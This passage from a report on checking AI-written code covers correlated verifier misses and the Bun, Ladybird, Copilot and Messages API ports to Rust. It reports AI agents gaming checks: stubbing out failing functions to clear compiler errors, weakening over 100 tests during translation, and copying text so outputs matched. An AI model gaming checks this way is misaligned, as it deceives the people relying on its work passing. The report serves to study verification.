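Changing the model therefore helps most, and rewording the prompt does almost nothing. The two models whose failures overlapped least achieved 69% of the possible gain with five programs. But no combination beat the best model working alone. The most reliable pair solved 97% of its problems, while GPT-OSS, the stronger of the two, solved 98% by itself.

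Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same mistake of judging a grid by overall quantities such as its size instead of by where the values lay. A vote can still help when the same misconception makes programs fail on different inputs. However, a verifier that reads the code and shares that misconception may miss most of the 34 faults.

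The study left out problems that nearly all the models solved or nearly all failed, so its percentages do not apply to current models on ordinary work. Ron and colleagues used newer models and still found strong overlap, which suggests that the general pattern does apply.

### The chance that two verifiers both miss a fault

The same arithmetic applies to two models that check code instead of writing it. Suppose that one verifier misses a share m₁ of the faults and another misses a share m₂. Let r be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one verifier is no guide to whether the other will miss the same fault, and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The chance that both miss a fault is

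m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

The first term is the chance that both models miss an error if their misses are independent, and the second adds the effect of overlap. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses this formula to grade how independent an AI auditor is of the system it audits.

If two verifiers each miss 30% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5%. The next table assumes that 10% of the code is faulty and that the verifiers never reject correct code.

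| Verifiers | Faults that get past all of them | Faulty share of the code that passes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 3.2% |
| Two, independent | 9% | 1.0% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 | 19.5% | 2.1% |
| Two that always miss the same faults | 30% | 3.2% |

For example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 functions are correct and 100 are faulty. Two independent verifiers let through 9 of the faulty ones, so 9 of the 909 accepted functions, or 1.0%, are faulty. If the verifiers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second verifier catches only half as many additional faults as an independent one would.

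Measured correlations are often not far below 0.5, though they come from tasks other than checking code. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and compared which errors six AI review systems detected. The correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged short texts, with pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60.

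Two verifiers with nothing in common can still make correlated mistakes, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose that half of all faults are obvious and each verifier misses 10% of them, while the other half are subtle and each verifier misses 50%. Each verifier then misses 30% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both miss 1% of the obvious faults and 25% of the subtle ones. Together they miss 13% of all faults, compared with 9% if their misses were independent overall. The correlation is about 0.19. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their model leaves this out, since it treats auditors with no shared components as independent.

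### Why a third or tenth verifier adds little

A client might try to make up for the overlap by adding verifiers. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey sampling for the number of independent opinions that a panel of n is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

At a correlation of 0.5, two verifiers are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, nine are equivalent to 1.8, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

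In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) works out what happens when code must pass several verifiers in a row. In the example below, half of the initial answers are wrong, and each verifier passes 30% of the wrong answers and all of the right ones. The figures are the share of wrong answers among those that pass every verifier.

| Verifiers in a row | Independent | Correlation of 0.3 |
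|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

With ten verifiers, assuming independence would underestimate the remaining errors by a factor of about 3,000, because each verifier removes the errors that are easiest to notice. Four similar verifiers have already missed any error that reaches the fifth, so the fifth is likely to miss it too.

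If every verifier shares a blind spot, adding more verifiers can't reduce the errors below a fixed level. Suppose 100 of 1,000 invoice functions are faulty, and 20 of those contain a misreading that no verifier from a given family of models notices. Even if these verifiers together catch the other 80, 900 correct functions and 20 faulty ones will pass, so 2.2% of the functions that pass will be wrong.

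Adding verifiers can make results worse if they sometimes reject correct code. Han shows that when few correct answers are safe from rejection but many wrong ones reliably pass, a long series of verifiers eventually removes correct answers faster than wrong ones. These results come from mathematics and simulation, and the numbers for a real set of verifiers depend on how the faults they miss overlap. A client can estimate the overlap by collecting faults the producer actually made and running the verifier on each at least twice. Planted faults and faults from another model are unsuitable because they may fall outside the blind spot that the producer and verifier share.

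### A fresh context or a different model

Giving the verifier a fresh context removes the overlap in mistakes that comes from the producer's conversation, and using a different model removes some of the overlap from shared training. Sion and April compared a same-model verifier with a different-model one on the 46 faults planted in their three small services. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each service and its tests. The verifier was either Sonnet 5.5 again or GPT-5.5, a model from another provider, and both started without the producer's conversation. Each verifier wrote tests from the specification, then read the code and added more. The table gives the share of faults that each set of tests caught, averaged over five runs.

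| Tests written by | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | All services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The producer | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Other provider's model | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The same model in a fresh context caught 11 of the 46 faults more often than the producer's tests did, one less often, and the other 34 equally often. It caught 13 faults more often than GPT-5.5 did and none less often. Neither result is likely to be due to chance.

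The fresh context helped the verifier check more thoroughly. In one planted fault, the key that prevents duplicate payments was tied to a login session instead of a user. Another fault made the same change to the marker that keeps a user's place in a long list. The producer had written both features correctly but never tested that they were tied to the user, so its tests missed both faults in all five runs. The verifier caught them in 6 of 10 cases.

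The same-model verifier also blocked more correct code. Every program in the experiment was correct, but its tests rejected the program in 14 of 15 runs, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5's tests. Most of these false rejects came from the defect in Sion and April's testing software that left some tests without their arguments. When they rescored the results with those tests working, the counts fell to 8 and 0. Only 0.7% of the same-model verifier's tests were actually wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a program. Rescoring hardly changed the detection rates, which came to 96% for the same model, 87% for GPT-5.5 and 85% for the producer.

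### When a second model's review adds something

Song's experiment suggests that a second review catches more errors when a different model does it. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the 30 pieces of work, and Song counted how many of the 150 planted errors each pair of reviews found together. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 64 errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%), a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

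In the second pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. The two models missed the same 65 errors, or 43%, whereas independent reviewers with the same detection rates would both have missed 36%. By the formula for joint misses, the correlation between these two models from different companies was about 0.31.

Claude's three reviews of the same material found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the published comparison uses one of the better pairings. But across all combinations of runs, even the worst mixed pair found more of the errors (44.7%) than the best Claude pair (42.7%). The automatic scoring is a more serious concern. It matched each finding to the list of planted errors by line number and keywords. The list was in Korean, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so the scoring may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.

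The two experiments disagree less than they seem to, because Sion and April replaced the verifier with a different model, while Song added a different model to the existing one. Song's results for single reviews are close to Sion and April's. GPT-5.4's overall score was not significantly better than Claude's, and on code Claude's F1 was 40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4. The outside models did clearly better only on the tutorials. Sion and April did not test whether adding GPT-5.5 to the same-model verifier would have caught more faults, although in their data GPT-5.5 did not catch any fault more often than that verifier did.

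Reviewer ability also affects both results. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of Song's planted errors and the mixed pair found 57% of the same set, which is not a significant difference. So much of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews could come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer of this material rather than from its differences from Claude. In Sion and April's experiment, the outside model may have been the weaker tester. It used about 70,000 tokens per service, compared with 126,000 for the same-model verifier, so it may also have done less work. Both papers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a model's independence from the effect of its ability.

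By the formula, a pair can miss fewer faults with a weaker second verifier if its errors are less correlated with the first's. Suppose the first verifier misses 30% of faults. If the second misses 20% and has a correlation of 0.5 with the first, the pair misses about 15%. If the second misses 40% but the correlation is only 0.1, the pair misses about 14%. A client who knows only that the second verifier comes from another company can't tell which case applies. Song's weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored lower than Claude reviewing its own work in the original session.

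A model from another company can also make mistakes of its own. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer flagged an existing tool or feature as non-existent.

Neither experiment tested whether a model overlooks its own real misreadings, which is what a client would most like to know. In Sion and April's experiment, the producer made no mistakes, and other people and models had designed the planted faults. The errors in Song's experiment were also planted. A better experiment would have several models write code, then have each model check the faulty programs from every model, including itself.

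### Leniency towards one's own errors

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, ran an experiment of this kind on questions about medical images. Six small open models answered the questions. Each model then judged the wrong answers of all six, in a fresh context and with no indication of which model had given each answer. The analysis accounted for some models accepting almost anything and some errors looking plausible to all the models.

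All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, with odds between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. At these ratios, a model that accepted half of the others' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own. Since the models did not know who had written an answer, the effect can't come from favouring a familiar name. A model may find the same wrong answer convincing each time. When the models solved the question again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible one in 79% of cases.

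A fresh context therefore does not remove this kind of leniency, though it helps with another kind. Han cites work by Tsui (2025) in which 14 open models, when checking their own work, missed on average 64.5% of the errors they had just made, even though they caught the same errors when they came from outside.

Jin and colleagues reduced false acceptances by making the check more specific. The model first identified a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival. It then looked for that detail in a fresh context without seeing either answer, and the verdict depended on what it found. The false acceptance rate was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that only hid the answer. In code review, the equivalent is to find an invoice on which the two rounding rules give different totals, then run the function on it.

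Medical images are very different from code, which is easier to check because a verifier can run it. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to count a model's approval of its own work as an independent opinion, even when the model gives it in a new session.

### Better producers make errors that are harder to find

Verifiers also miss more errors when a stronger model made them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check each other's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As the model writing the answers became stronger, verifiers recognised a substantially smaller share of the wrong answers and only a slightly larger share of the right ones. Checking by GPT-4o closed about three quarters of the performance gap between a 9-billion-parameter model and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family, because the smaller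 model's errors were easier to remove.

This matters for code, as a hypothetical example shows. If 20% of a producer's functions are faulty and the verifier misses a fifth of the faults, 4 of every 84 functions that pass are faulty, or 4.8%. If a better producer makes half as many faulty functions but the verifier misses two fifths of them, 4 of every 94 functions that pass are faulty, or 4.3%. Halving the number of faulty functions before checking therefore lowers the fault rate after checking by only about half a percentage point. The study used models that are now old and did not test code, so the size of the effect for current coding agents is uncertain.

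Evidence conflicts on whether stronger models share more of their errors. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, mainly on multiple-choice questions. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger of their twelve models had more distinctive failures. The weaker ones often made the same simple mistakes, such as choosing a method too slow for large inputs, and the stronger ones avoided them. The difference may come from the tasks, since a multiple-choice question offers only a few ways to be wrong.

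### Disagreement between programs as a warning

Agreement between programs is only weak evidence that they are right, but if only one output can be correct, disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) base a measurement on this in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*. A model writes several programs for one task, and the researchers run them on generated inputs to estimate I, the probability that two randomly chosen programs give different outputs on a random input.

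Let E be the probability that a randomly chosen program is wrong on a random input. Two programs can differ only if the first or the second is wrong, so I is at most E + E, and therefore

E ≥ I/2.

Suppose a model writes ten invoice functions, and for one invoice eight return 3.47 and two return 3.48. Two functions chosen at random, with repeats allowed, differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, so at least half that percentage of the outputs, 16%, must be wrong. The true figure is 20% if 3.47 is correct and 80% if 3.48 is. The disagreement rate shows that some functions are wrong but doesn't identify them.

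Valentin and colleagues tried this with 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, using ten programs per task and 1,000 inputs. The programs disagreed on 69% of the tasks with at least some wrong outputs in one set and 66% in the other. Comparing more programs revealed more of these tasks. For GPT-4o, two programs per task revealed 33% to 40% of them, ten revealed 70% to 72%, and fifty revealed 81% to 82%, though using fifty costs about five times as much as using ten. Setting the model to vary its output more also helped.

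The method can't raise a false alarm if each input has only one correct output. If the specification doesn't determine which output is correct, a disagreement may instead reveal a question to ask the client, as in Dai and colleagues' example of the empty word.

Errors were less common when the programs all agreed. On one set of tasks, the average error rate was 30% overall and 19% on tasks where the programs all agreed. On the other set, it was 11% overall and 5% where they agreed. Every program shares some of these remaining errors. For example, if all ten invoice functions round on every line, they all return 3.48, and I is zero however many invoices the tester tries.

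## What each kind of check caught in large AI-written ports

In May 2026, AI agents rewrote Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, in the programming language Rust. A large existing test suite, a strict compiler and AI reviewers all checked the same code, so the project allows a rare comparison of what each catches. The main account is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) by Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, who directed the work.

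Sumner discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that the agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. These ties give Sumner a reason to present the project favourably, though the account also describes several failures in detail.

### How the checks worked

The old Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must free memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, so Sumner wanted to port Bun to Rust while changing its behaviour as little as possible. The agents translated 1,448 files one by one, following a written guide that gave a Rust replacement for each Zig pattern.

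Bun's tests are in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could check both versions without translation. On Linux, one run makes 1,386,826 assertions in 60,624 tests. The suite existed before the agents started, and Sumner reports that no test was skipped or deleted.

For every change, one agent wrote the code and at least two others, each in a fresh context, looked for reasons it was wrong. These reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning. During the translation, they also looked for differences between the Rust code and the Zig original. Another agent then applied the fixes.

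The table sorts the known faults by what found them.

| Found by | Number | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Rust compiler | About 16,000 errors | Unfinished or inconsistent code, and some misuse of memory |
| Test suite | Failures in 972 of about 4,200 test files | Behaviour that differed from what a test expected |
| AI reviewers | "Many", of which Sumner describes three | Code that compiled and looked plausible but was wrong |
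| Nothing before the merge | 19 known regressions | Mostly lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently |

The numbers can't be compared directly, because one mistake can cause dozens of compiler errors or make many test files fail. Many of the compiler errors were also just gaps in an unfinished translation.

### A list of errors, and agents that emptied functions to shorten it

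The agents translated everything before trying to compile any of it. Sumner then used the compiler's errors as a to-do list. A script ran the compiler on one part of the program at a time, grouped the errors by file and divided them among 64 agents. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a software engineering newsletter, that the agents worked through this stage on their own from midnight until 11:30 a.m.

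An agent can clear a compiler error without fixing the underlying problem. When told to get all the code to compile, some agents replaced the failing functions with *stubs*, which compile but do not do the original function's job. For example, an invoice function that always returns zero would compile. The agents also began writing long comments defending their workarounds.

Sumner added a rule to the reviewers' instructions instead of repairing the stubs by hand. The reviewers had to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of comment to justify it, and have the code fixed. Sumner reports that both habits stopped within a few hours. The test suite would probably have exposed many of the stubs later, but only where a test called the stubbed function, and while hundreds of test files were failing for other reasons.

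Once the program compiled and could run tests, the failing test files became the next list of things to fix. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing files had fallen from 972 to 23. The whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor on 14 May, 11 days after the project began. Sumner checked by hand that the tests were really running, tried some commands and merged the code.

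At least one test failure before the merge was a false reject. The test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 nested tables and expected an error, because the old version ran out of space reading it. The Rust version needed less space and read the file successfully, so the test failed.

### What the reviewers caught

One of Sumner's three examples concerns a pipe, a channel through which Bun reads the output of another program. To close it, Bun calls a library named libuv, which does not finish the job at once:

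1. Bun asks libuv to close the pipe. Libuv notes where the pipe is in memory and returns immediately.
2. The Rust function reaches its end, and Rust automatically frees the memory that the function was using for the pipe.
3. A moment later, libuv finishes closing the pipe, using memory that Bun has already freed.
4. Libuv then calls a function that frees the same memory a second time.

Either mistake can crash a program or corrupt its data. The compiler accepted the code because Rust's guarantees do not cover what an outside library does with a memory address. A reviewer noticed that the closing was asynchronous and proposed keeping the memory in place until libuv has finished.

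The tests might have caught this fault as well. Before the port, Bun's team ran its suite with a memory-error detector on every change, and the detector would report such a fault if a test closed a pipe in this way. Nobody repeated the port without reviewers, so it's unclear how many of the problems they found the tests would have caught anyway, or how much longer the work would have taken. The commits that Sumner cites name the review behind each fix, so someone could answer part of this by undoing such fixes one at a time and seeing whether any test fails.

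The reviewers ran on the same model as the agents that wrote the code, so they may have shared its misconceptions about Zig or Rust.

### Two regressions that passed every check

Sumner counts 19 known *regressions*, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, and says the team has fixed them all. One came from an assertion in Bun's own code. Programmers usually build a program in two forms, a debug build with extra checks for themselves and a release build for users. The original Zig line added a file to a list and asserted that the file had landed in the right position, and it added the file in both builds. The agents translated the line with Rust's `debug_assert!`, which looks equivalent, but Rust leaves everything inside a `debug_assert!` out of the release build, so that build never added the file.

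As a result, *hot reloading*, which updates a web page while its developer edits the code, broke in some projects that used the React library. The debug build worked. Since the suite passed, either no test covered this case or the tests that did ran only on a debug build. Testing such a project on the release build would have exposed the fault. A simple source-code check that flags each `debug_assert!` containing a call that changes something could have found it without running any tests.

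Another regression came from a table in which Bun stores long filenames. When the main part of the table is full, further names go into overflow blocks. In the Zig version each block held 2,048 names. The agent that translated this code wrote 64 instead, with a comment describing the value as a stand-in until a later phase, and nobody replaced it. Sumner gives the effect on the table's capacity as a fall from 8.4 million names to 270,272. The figures fit a main part of 8,192 names and 4,095 overflow blocks:

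8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752

8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272.

Bun crashed on real projects with more than 270,272 names. The crash came from an old mistake in the Zig code, which miscounted the blocks by one. The agents had copied the mistake, but hardly any project could have triggered it at the old size.

If both versions had been run on a generated project with 300,000 long filenames, the old one would have worked and the new one would have crashed. An ordinary project would have shown no difference between them. Searching the code for comments that mark a value as temporary would have taken much less work, and it would also have found this one before the merge. The reviewers evidently didn't find it with their rule about long comments.

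### Why reading the code side by side missed them

The other two regressions that Sumner explains also involve code that looks right. When reading text stored in two-byte units, the Zig version of Bun ignored a leftover byte at the end, but the Rust version crashed. A property-based test with files of random length would have found this quickly, because about half of them would have an odd number of bytes. In the last case, Bun's update command printed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr", because the Rust version processed colour codes after inserting the name instead of before. Comparing the printed output of the two versions would have exposed the extra letter.

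According to Sumner, most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A reviewer who compares the files line by line can easily miss this because the lines match. Running both versions on the same input can expose the difference, but someone has to choose an input that triggers it.

The count of 19 covers the eight weeks between the merge and Sumner's account, when the Rust version was available mainly as a preview and inside Claude Code, which had used it since June. After the merge, the team also set up a tool that continuously feeds generated inputs to Bun's parsers, which read code and configuration files. The tool had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

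The old version's bugs are another reason not to rely too heavily on a passing test suite. Sumner reports that the upcoming release, Bun 1.4.0, fixes 128 bugs found in the last Zig version. The team had developed that version against the same suite, so its more than a million assertions had missed at least that many bugs.

### Code that no person has read in full

Two days after the merge, Liu, a programmer who writes about Zig, sharply criticized the port in *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite*. Liu points out that Claude both wrote and reviewed the code. Two bots had approved the change, but the one human reviewer listed had not yet responded. Liu concludes that no person had read all of the new code, and that engineers investigating a serious failure months later will face a program nobody understands.

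Liu also argues that passing tests confirm only known behaviour in known situations. The tests may not cover error handling, unusual inputs under heavy load or several operations running at once. In Liu's view, an AI translator makes each function behave like the original in isolation but can break rules that span many functions and that only the original programmer knows.

In an account published in July, Sumner offers an answer, though without mentioning Liu. Sumner read much of the code alongside the Zig original and checked that the reviewers were catching real differences and enforcing the guides. Sumner adds that the Rust code keeps the structure of the Zig code, so anyone who understood the old version can understand the new one.

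This does not contradict Liu's main point, since reading all 1,009,272 added lines in 11 days would have meant reading about 92,000 a day. But the close resemblance weakens the claim that nobody understands the program, because the people who know the old design still know where to look. Gergely's conditions for repeating the project include an engineer with deep knowledge of the code, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily. The tokens for Bun cost about $165,000 at list prices.

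The known regressions support Liu's view of the limits of tests. The fault in the filename table, for example, appears only at an unusual size. The regressions give less support to the theory about translation. In three of the four that Sumner explains, a single line or function behaved differently from its original, and Liu expected an AI translator to avoid that kind of mistake. Violations of rules that span many functions could take longer to appear, so eight weeks of use can't rule them out.

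GitHub split a similar job into smaller pieces. In 2026, agents ported its Copilot runtime, which runs the sessions, tools and model calls of GitHub's coding agent, from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub led the port and describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, while GitHub kept releasing new versions.

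That averages about 6,000 lines per pull request, which is still long but far easier to review than a million lines at once. Moving one part at a time also lets a team test each new part inside a program that otherwise works. Even so, no person read all 800,000 lines (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*).

### Ladybird's requirement of identical output

The Ladybird browser project used a much stricter comparison. In early 2026, its founder Andreas Kling ported part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust with Claude Code and Codex. This part reads a JavaScript program, builds a tree that represents its structure, and turns the tree into *bytecode*, simple instructions that the rest of the engine runs. Kling (2026) reports in *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* that the port took about two weeks and came to about 25,000 lines.

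Kling required the old and new versions to produce the same output, byte for byte. They did so on all 52,898 tests in test262, the standard conformance suite for JavaScript, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests, with no regressions. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every script on the pages. The Rust version is now the default, but a setting still runs both versions and compares them (Ladybird, 2026).

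An ordinary test checks only what its author thought to assert, so it can miss a wrong compiler instruction that doesn't affect the tested result. Comparing all the bytecode from both versions exposes any difference between them, but it also rejects correct code that does the job differently. The Rust version therefore has to imitate details of the C++ version, such as how it assigns temporary storage, and Kling plans to simplify the code only after retiring the old version.

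This approach suits a program that turns one piece of text into another. Much of what Bun does, such as answering web requests, depends on timing and other machines, so two correct runs may differ. But a similar comparison could have covered Bun's parsers and printed messages, and it might have exposed the "oxfmtr" fault.

Kling also had different models review the code for mistakes in several passes, but does not report what they found. The test results do not show that Ladybird's port went better than Bun's. Ladybird's tests showed zero regressions, but Bun's tests also showed none when Sumner merged the port, and its 19 regressions were found afterwards.

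### Ports without a reliable test suite

Most projects don't have a test suite that works in both languages. *「100万行コード移行は4年がかり」はもう昔話 Claude Codeで「2週間」に縮める6ステップ／ベストプラクティス* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT, summarises a guide to large ports that Anthropic published in July 2026. The guide recommends rewriting the old tests to run on both versions and having an adversarial agent check that the rewritten tests are no weaker. It then recommends confirming that the tests pass on the old code and fail on deliberately broken code.

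In one example from the guide, Anthropic's Mike Krieger ported an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He had no suitable tests, so he built a comparison from seven realistic scenarios. The new code went through three adversarial reviews, and a final check compared the output of every command with the Python version's. He treated any change in behaviour as a bug.

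Anthropic's port of its Messages API, the service that customers and Anthropic's own products use to reach Claude, shows why the guide warns about weakened tests. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that users of a live service often rely on quirks that no test covers. Claude wrote the first version of the core code in about a week. A Russian news report, *Claude переписал API, через который работает сам Claude, на Rust* (2026), gives the results of the first checks. In April the new version passed about 98% of the tests but matched the old service's results on only about a quarter of real requests. The model had also weakened more than 100 checks while translating the tests from Python, so they no longer caught errors reliably.

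Both percentages can be true because a difference in one common feature can affect most requests while causing only a few tests to fail. Some mismatches may also have been harmless, but anyone who relied on the 98% would have greatly overestimated how closely the new service matched the old one.

The engineers then sent real requests to both versions and compared the results at each stage of processing. Agents fixed the differences, and engineers checked every fix. In one case the new version was missing a tool's description, and an agent copied the text into the files to make the results match. The output was now the same, so the comparison could not have exposed this workaround, but the engineer who read the change rejected it. Anthropic moved public traffic to the new version in September, about five months after those first results.

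## Deciding which check each claim about the code needs

Anthropic compared the outputs of its new and old APIs to see whether they matched, but a match didn't show that the new code was acceptable. Most programs need several checks, because "the code works" combines claims about output, security, speed, maintainability and whether the code does what the client wants.

The reliability of a check depends on the claim being checked, so a general ranking of checks is little help in choosing one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ranks checks by reliability, describing compilers and tests as deterministic, a second model's judgement as probabilistic, and expert review as the gold standard. However, a compiler that always gives the same result still cannot check whether a value should be 3.47 or 3.48, and an expert reading code is a poor judge of how fast it runs.

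### A procedure in six steps

1. *List the claims.* Word each one so that someone could show it to be false. "The invoice service is secure" is too vague, while "no customer can open another customer's invoice" can be tested.
2. *Name what would defend a pass.* It might be a written rule, an older program, recorded data or a person's decision.
3. *Ask whether the producer controls it.* The four questions about authorship, access, optimisation and shared readings apply here. If the producer does control it, look for another source.
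4. *Measure how much the check covers.* Mutation testing shows which planted faults the tests miss, and a list of the kinds of input shows which kinds have no test.
5. *Give the uncovered part to a second model in a fresh context.* Require a counterexample for every fault it reports.
6. *Send what remains to a person.* This includes disputed findings, questions that the specification leaves open and claims that nobody could test.

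The order saves effort, since the second model does not spend time on matters that a program can settle.

The second model needs the requirements, the changed code and a way to run it. It is less clear whether it should also see the record of the producer's work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers with and without that record, using seven coding models. Reviewers that saw the record helped more on command-line tasks and less on visual tasks, with mixed results on software issues. Reading it also raised the reviewer's cost by 29% to 43% on the two coding benchmarks. The paper recommends leaving the record out by default.

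A claim that no check could settle should not count as a pass. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for auditing AI-generated code, has reviewers mark each item as pass, fail or unknown. For the most important items, it treats "unknown" as a conditional fail until someone has checked by hand. According to UT Austin, reaching the limit on review rounds does not certify the code, so a review that ends with a serious fault still in dispute should not count as a pass either.

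A person should also look at changes that review agents handle badly. The agents in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that depend on distant parts of the code. On one company's private code, their detection rate was up to 25.5 points lower than on public projects, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project.

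### The procedure applied to the invoice function

Suppose the client has the written rounding rule and 12,000 past invoices from the old accounting package, and the agent can edit neither. The new function matches all 12,000 totals. But 9,000 of the invoices have only one line, so both rounding methods give the same total, and at most 3,000 invoices test the rounding rule. None of the 12,000 is a refund, so they don't test how the function handles refunds.

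The client therefore asks a second model to look for a refund that goes wrong. The model tries cancelling the invoice that has three lines of 1.05 euros. The lines add up to −3.15, and the exact tax is −0.315. The function rounds halves up, as instructed, which turns the negative tax into −0.31. It returns a total of −3.46, so the customer gets back 0.01 euros less than the 3.47 they paid.

The function does what the rule literally requires, so only the client can decide whether the missing cent is a fault. If it is, the client adds a sentence about refunds to the rule, and the refund becomes a test. One run of the function raised this question, which further comparisons with the past invoices would never have revealed.

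The table applies the procedure to each claim about the function and the service around it.

| Claim | Check | Likely failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals follow the client's rule | Property test of the rule, and comparison with past invoices | Some kinds of invoice, such as refunds, are missing | A second model constructs the missing kinds |
| No customer can open another's invoice | Requests by one customer for another's invoices | The tests miss a route, such as search or export | An attacking agent tries the running service |
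| An invoice of 1,000 lines takes under 50 milliseconds | Timing on a machine that the client controls | The test invoices avoid the slow case | Vary the size and content, and see how the time grows |
| A programmer can safely change the tax rate | A fresh agent makes the change on a copy | The agent succeeds, but the code is still hard for people to follow | A programmer reads the code and the trial change |
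| Rounding once is what the client wants | The client approves worked examples | The client approves a rule without seeing its effect | Show both totals, 3.47 and 3.48, and ask which is right |

### Four larger tasks

The same steps lead to different checks when the task changes.

| Task | Main check | Likely failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port a library | Run both versions on recorded and generated inputs | No input triggers the difference | A second model looks for operations that behave differently in the two languages |
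| Build a feature from a written specification | Tests that a separate verifier writes before seeing the code | The specification leaves a case open, or the tests try each feature only on its own | Put open cases to the client, and test features in combination |
| Look for security holes | Tests of each written access rule, then an attacking agent | The agent finds nothing because it missed the hole | Plant known holes and count how many it finds |
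| Judge a design | A second model applies the client's written criteria and cites the code | The model applies its own taste | A person chooses between specific alternatives |

One of Zhang and colleagues' tasks was to rewrite a program from COBOL, an old business language, in Python. The producer compared the two programs' results for valid and invalid transactions and declared the job done. A separate reviewer then tried a subtraction that gives a negative result. COBOL stored the result in a field without a sign, but the Python version wrote a minus sign, which broke the record format. The producer reproduced the difference and fixed it, and the program passed the benchmark's tests. Without a reviewer, the same model also ran its own comparisons and declared success, but its program failed the tests. Comparison with the old program could have exposed the fault from the start, but the producer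 needed a second model to suggest the right input.

If the client adds discount codes to the invoice service, the written specification may define how discounts and tax work without defining which is applied first. A verifier that writes its tests first will find this gap before any code exists.

*Security.* A rule such as "customers can open only their own invoices" can be tested like any other requirement. No external oracle can check the broader claim that a service has no security holes, and the best of the eight models that reviewed real vulnerabilities missed about a fifth of them. A client can accept any hole that an attacking agent demonstrates as real, but should judge a report of no holes by how many deliberately planted holes the same agent found.

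Some design work has a visible result that a second model can inspect. Zhang and colleagues gave agents 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game or an interactive 3D product viewer. Human raters compared the results with and without review, and didn't know which was which. They preferred the independently reviewed results by a net margin of 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points, depending on how the review was set up. Having the agent recheck its own work gained only 2.7 points. Results were better when the reviewer had to look at the finished product, especially if it had also read the record of the agent's work. A second model can therefore improve work that has no right answer, although the raters all worked for one company and each version of the review was tried on the same few tasks.

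The comparison can be firmer if an existing product defines how the result should look. In *WebAnything* (2026), agents rebuild websites, and a separate verifier compares the new pages with evidence from the original. The system freezes the rebuilt site during each check so that nobody can repair it partway through.

### When an adversarial agent adds little, and when it is needed

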